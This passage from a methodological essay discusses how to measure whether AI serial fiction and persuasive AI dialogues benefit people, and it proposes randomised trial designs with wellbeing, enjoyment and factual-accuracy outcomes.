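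The test made hindsight unusually easy. Participants were assigned their requirements, nobody took a television home, and the researchers knew the one fact that mattered and revealed it minutes later. To train a storyteller this way, a simulation would have to predict how a particular reader will sleep and feel after months of reading, and nobody has shown that a model can do this. For a persuasive essay, someone would have to tell the simulated reader the truth about the subject, because otherwise that reader would be as content as a real reader who never learned it.

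Delayed ratings from real people have the same weakness. People also remember striking moments better than dull ones, so a month later a reader may recall one excellent chapter and forget twenty poor ones.

Regret is a more specific signal than engagement or enjoyment, and returning a purchase is stronger evidence of regret than a rating. But people can regret a good decision that turned out badly, and they don't regret a harm they never connect to its cause. For example, a reader who stays up late with AI-generated fiction may blame work for being tired every morning.

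Reflective endorsement deals with some of these problems by giving people the relevant information before asking whether they approve. But someone has to choose that information, and it can itself be persuasive, as the correction was in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. With fiction, people may also disown harmless pleasures. A reader might feel on reflection that they should have read Tolstoy instead of an AI serial, even though they would soon have given up on Tolstoy and the serial cheered them up every night.

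### Measuring people's lives instead of their opinions

Economists can measure how much people value a product by offering to pay them to stop using it, but the amount people ask for can also reflect habit or the fear of being the only one to leave, as it did with TikTok. It also doesn't account for harms people don't know about. For example, a reader misled by an AI's political arguments might ask for a lot of money to stop reading them.

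Validated wellbeing scales measure how people's lives are going without mentioning the product. Researchers have checked that the answers are reasonably stable and agree with other signs of wellbeing, but the scales can easily miss small pleasures. If a serial makes one hour a day 10 points more enjoyable, it raises the average over 16 waking hours by only about 0.6 points. Someone answering questions about the past fortnight may not notice a change that small, although a hedonist would count all of it as a benefit. Asking people how they feel at random moments in the day is a better way to detect it.

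A scale can also measure the wrong part of a person's life. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) divide wellbeing into thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and argue that training on in-the-moment preferences neglects slow changes in all four. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A mood questionnaire would probably have missed that loss. Someone who writes stories with an AI might be cheerful and prolific while becoming less able to write alone, which may or may not matter to them.

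Measuring people's behaviour outside the system avoids some of the problems of self-report. Researchers can record how long readers sleep, how often they see friends, or whether they apologise after a quarrel. But it is often unclear whether a change is an improvement. A reader who goes out less may be withdrawing from friends or may have stopped attending parties they always hated. Collecting records of sleep and phone calls is also intrusive, and people who agree to share them may differ from people who refuse.

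Expert judges are most useful for checking facts, as when economists assess an essay's claims about rent. They can also notice when an essay leaves out the main objection. With a story, experts can't tell from the text how the reader would otherwise have spent the evening. The creative-writing graduates who judged AI excerpts could assess the quality of the prose, but not whether reading it had helped a lonely person.

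AI judges are cheaper, and developers use them heavily, but they can be poor measures even of engagement. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then compared AI judges' rankings with the users' rankings, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

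| Ranking method | Average correlation with users' ranking | Picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Guessing at random | 0.00 | 25% |
| Predictor using scores for logic, emotion and expression | 0.36 | 44% |

When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write answers that would be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, popularity was more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and it had a weak negative relationship with explicit reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that people will like what an AI judge scores highly, and these results give no reason to think people will benefit from it. Votes don't measure benefit either, so a judge that scores sound reasoning above a memorable phrase could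 still be closer to what helps readers. AI judges are more reliable for narrow checks, such as whether an essay's statistics match their source.

### Who is missing from the average

Any trial that relies on questionnaires is vulnerable to biased answers. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, or may not want to admit that a serial they spent three months reading was a waste of time. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing two versions of a serial without telling participants which one they are reading. But participants will always know whether they are reading a serial at all, so a trial that compares reading one with not reading one needs some evidence beyond self-report.

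Drop-out can reverse a study's result. Suppose 100 people use each serial in the earlier example, and half of the troubled people using version B leave before the final survey. The survey then covers 50 contented people with wellbeing of 67 and 25 troubled people with wellbeing of 47. Their average is 60.3, compared with 60 for version A, so version B appears slightly better even though it lowered everyone's wellbeing by 3 points. The best protection is often to pay people to answer the final survey even if they have stopped reading.

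Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. If a serial raised wellbeing by 0.2 points for 98% of readers and lowered it by 10 points for the other 2%, the average would hardly move. Harm to such a small group is a realistic worry for fiction, because an equally small share of users produced most of the fiction conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied. Researchers should name the groups they will examine before they see the results, since anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find one that appears harmed only because of chance. Short experiments are especially likely to mislead here. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such experiments over-represent very active users and can miss people who didn't open the app that week.

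People who never use the content won't appear in the data. Researchers testing sycophantic advice about a quarrel would not normally survey the other person involved, and those testing AI fan fiction would not survey writers who stop posting. Denton and colleagues also describe society-wide effects, such as creative ideas becoming more alike. A trial that randomly assigns individuals can't detect these, because both groups live in the same society. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or book clubs to use an AI or not, and survey everyone in them, including people who never open it. This takes many more participants, and even a school is too small to reveal a change in a country's literature.

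### A trial of AI serial fiction

To find out whether a nightly AI serial benefits its readers, researchers could recruit adults who want to read one, since they are the people the app would serve. They would randomly assign each person to one of four groups for six months:

- An AI serial tuned to maximise reading time.
- A serial by the same model without that tuning.
- A human-written serial of the same genre and length, in the same app.
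- Evenings as usual, with free access to the app after the trial.

The main comparison would be between people who read an AI serial and people who spend their evenings as usual. Comparing the two AI serials would test whether the version that keeps people reading longer also benefits them more. Six months should be long enough for the novelty to fade, since it began to fade within a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

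The main outcomes would be a validated wellbeing scale at six months and enjoyment of the evening. To measure enjoyment, the researchers would message people in all four groups at random times on random evenings and ask how they felt, whatever they were doing. Unlike chapter ratings, these responses would also cover the enjoyment of whatever the serial replaced. The researchers would also record sleep with a wristband, ask how much time people spent with others, and survey a willing member of each household. Every morning, readers could set a limit on that night's chapters, which would show whether they read more than they had planned. Three months after the trial, the researchers would survey people again to see whether any effect had lasted.

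With 1,600 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who gave up in the second week, because the serial may benefit only the people who finish it.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against benefit. They might decide that the AI serial has failed if the results rule out a gain of 0.1 standard deviations over usual evenings in either wellbeing or enjoyment. The confidence intervals would extend about 0.07 either side of the estimates, so estimates of zero on both outcomes would be enough. If enjoyment rose and wellbeing fell, the answer would depend on how much each matters, so the researchers should also say beforehand how large a fall in wellbeing they would accept for a given gain in enjoyment. If the tuned serial kept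 people reading for longer than the untuned one but left them no better off than the untuned one did, reading time would have failed as a guide to benefit, even if both serials were better than usual evenings.

The trial could still miss rare harms. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, includes an item for commenting on whether a trial that uses a surrogate is large and long enough to capture harm. A harm that affects one reader in 500 would appear in about three people per group here, too few to distinguish from chance. The company would need to interview its heaviest readers and keep looking for these harms after launch.

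### A trial of a persuasive dialogue

A trial of persuasion has to measure what people know, because someone can be contented and misinformed. Researchers could ask specialists to agree on 40 factual claims about housing policy, half of them true and half false. Each participant would give their opinion on a few claims and then spend 15 minutes on one of them in one of four ways:

- Talking to an AI instructed to persuade them that the claim is true or that it is false, chosen at random.
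- Talking to an AI instructed to explain the evidence without trying to persuade them.
- Finding out about the claim however they normally would, including by asking a friend.
- Talking to an AI about something unrelated.

The most important comparison group is people who get the information in their usual way, because an AI can leave people better informed than an unrelated chat does and still be worse than ten minutes with a search engine. Including this group would meet the kind of objection that Tappin raised about research on flattery.

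The main outcome would be how accurately participants answer factual questions one month after the conversation, with a small payment for each correct answer so that they report what they really think. The test should include related facts that the conversation didn't cover, since a misleading argument can also distort people's beliefs about those. Participants would also explain the best case against their own view, which would show whether they had learned the reasons or only the conclusion. They would rate the conversation too, so that researchers could compare the ratings with what participants had learned.

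After the one-month test, a randomly chosen half of the participants would see the AI's instructions, a list of its false or misleading claims, and the strongest argument it had left out. A week later they would say what they believed and whether they were glad to have changed their minds. The other half would see this information only after a final test at six months, so the researchers could measure how long the effect lasts without correction. People who talked to an AI arguing for a falsehood need the correction anyway, for ethical reasons.

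It would count against benefit if, after a month, people who talked to the persuasive AI were no more accurate than people who had found out for themselves, however highly they rated the conversation, or if most of those who changed their minds changed them back once they saw how the AI had argued. Researchers should report separately how accuracy changes when the AI argues for the truth and when it argues against it. If the AI raises accuracy by 12 points in the first case and lowers it by 12 points in the second, a service that sells both kinds of argument equally often leaves its users no better informed on average.
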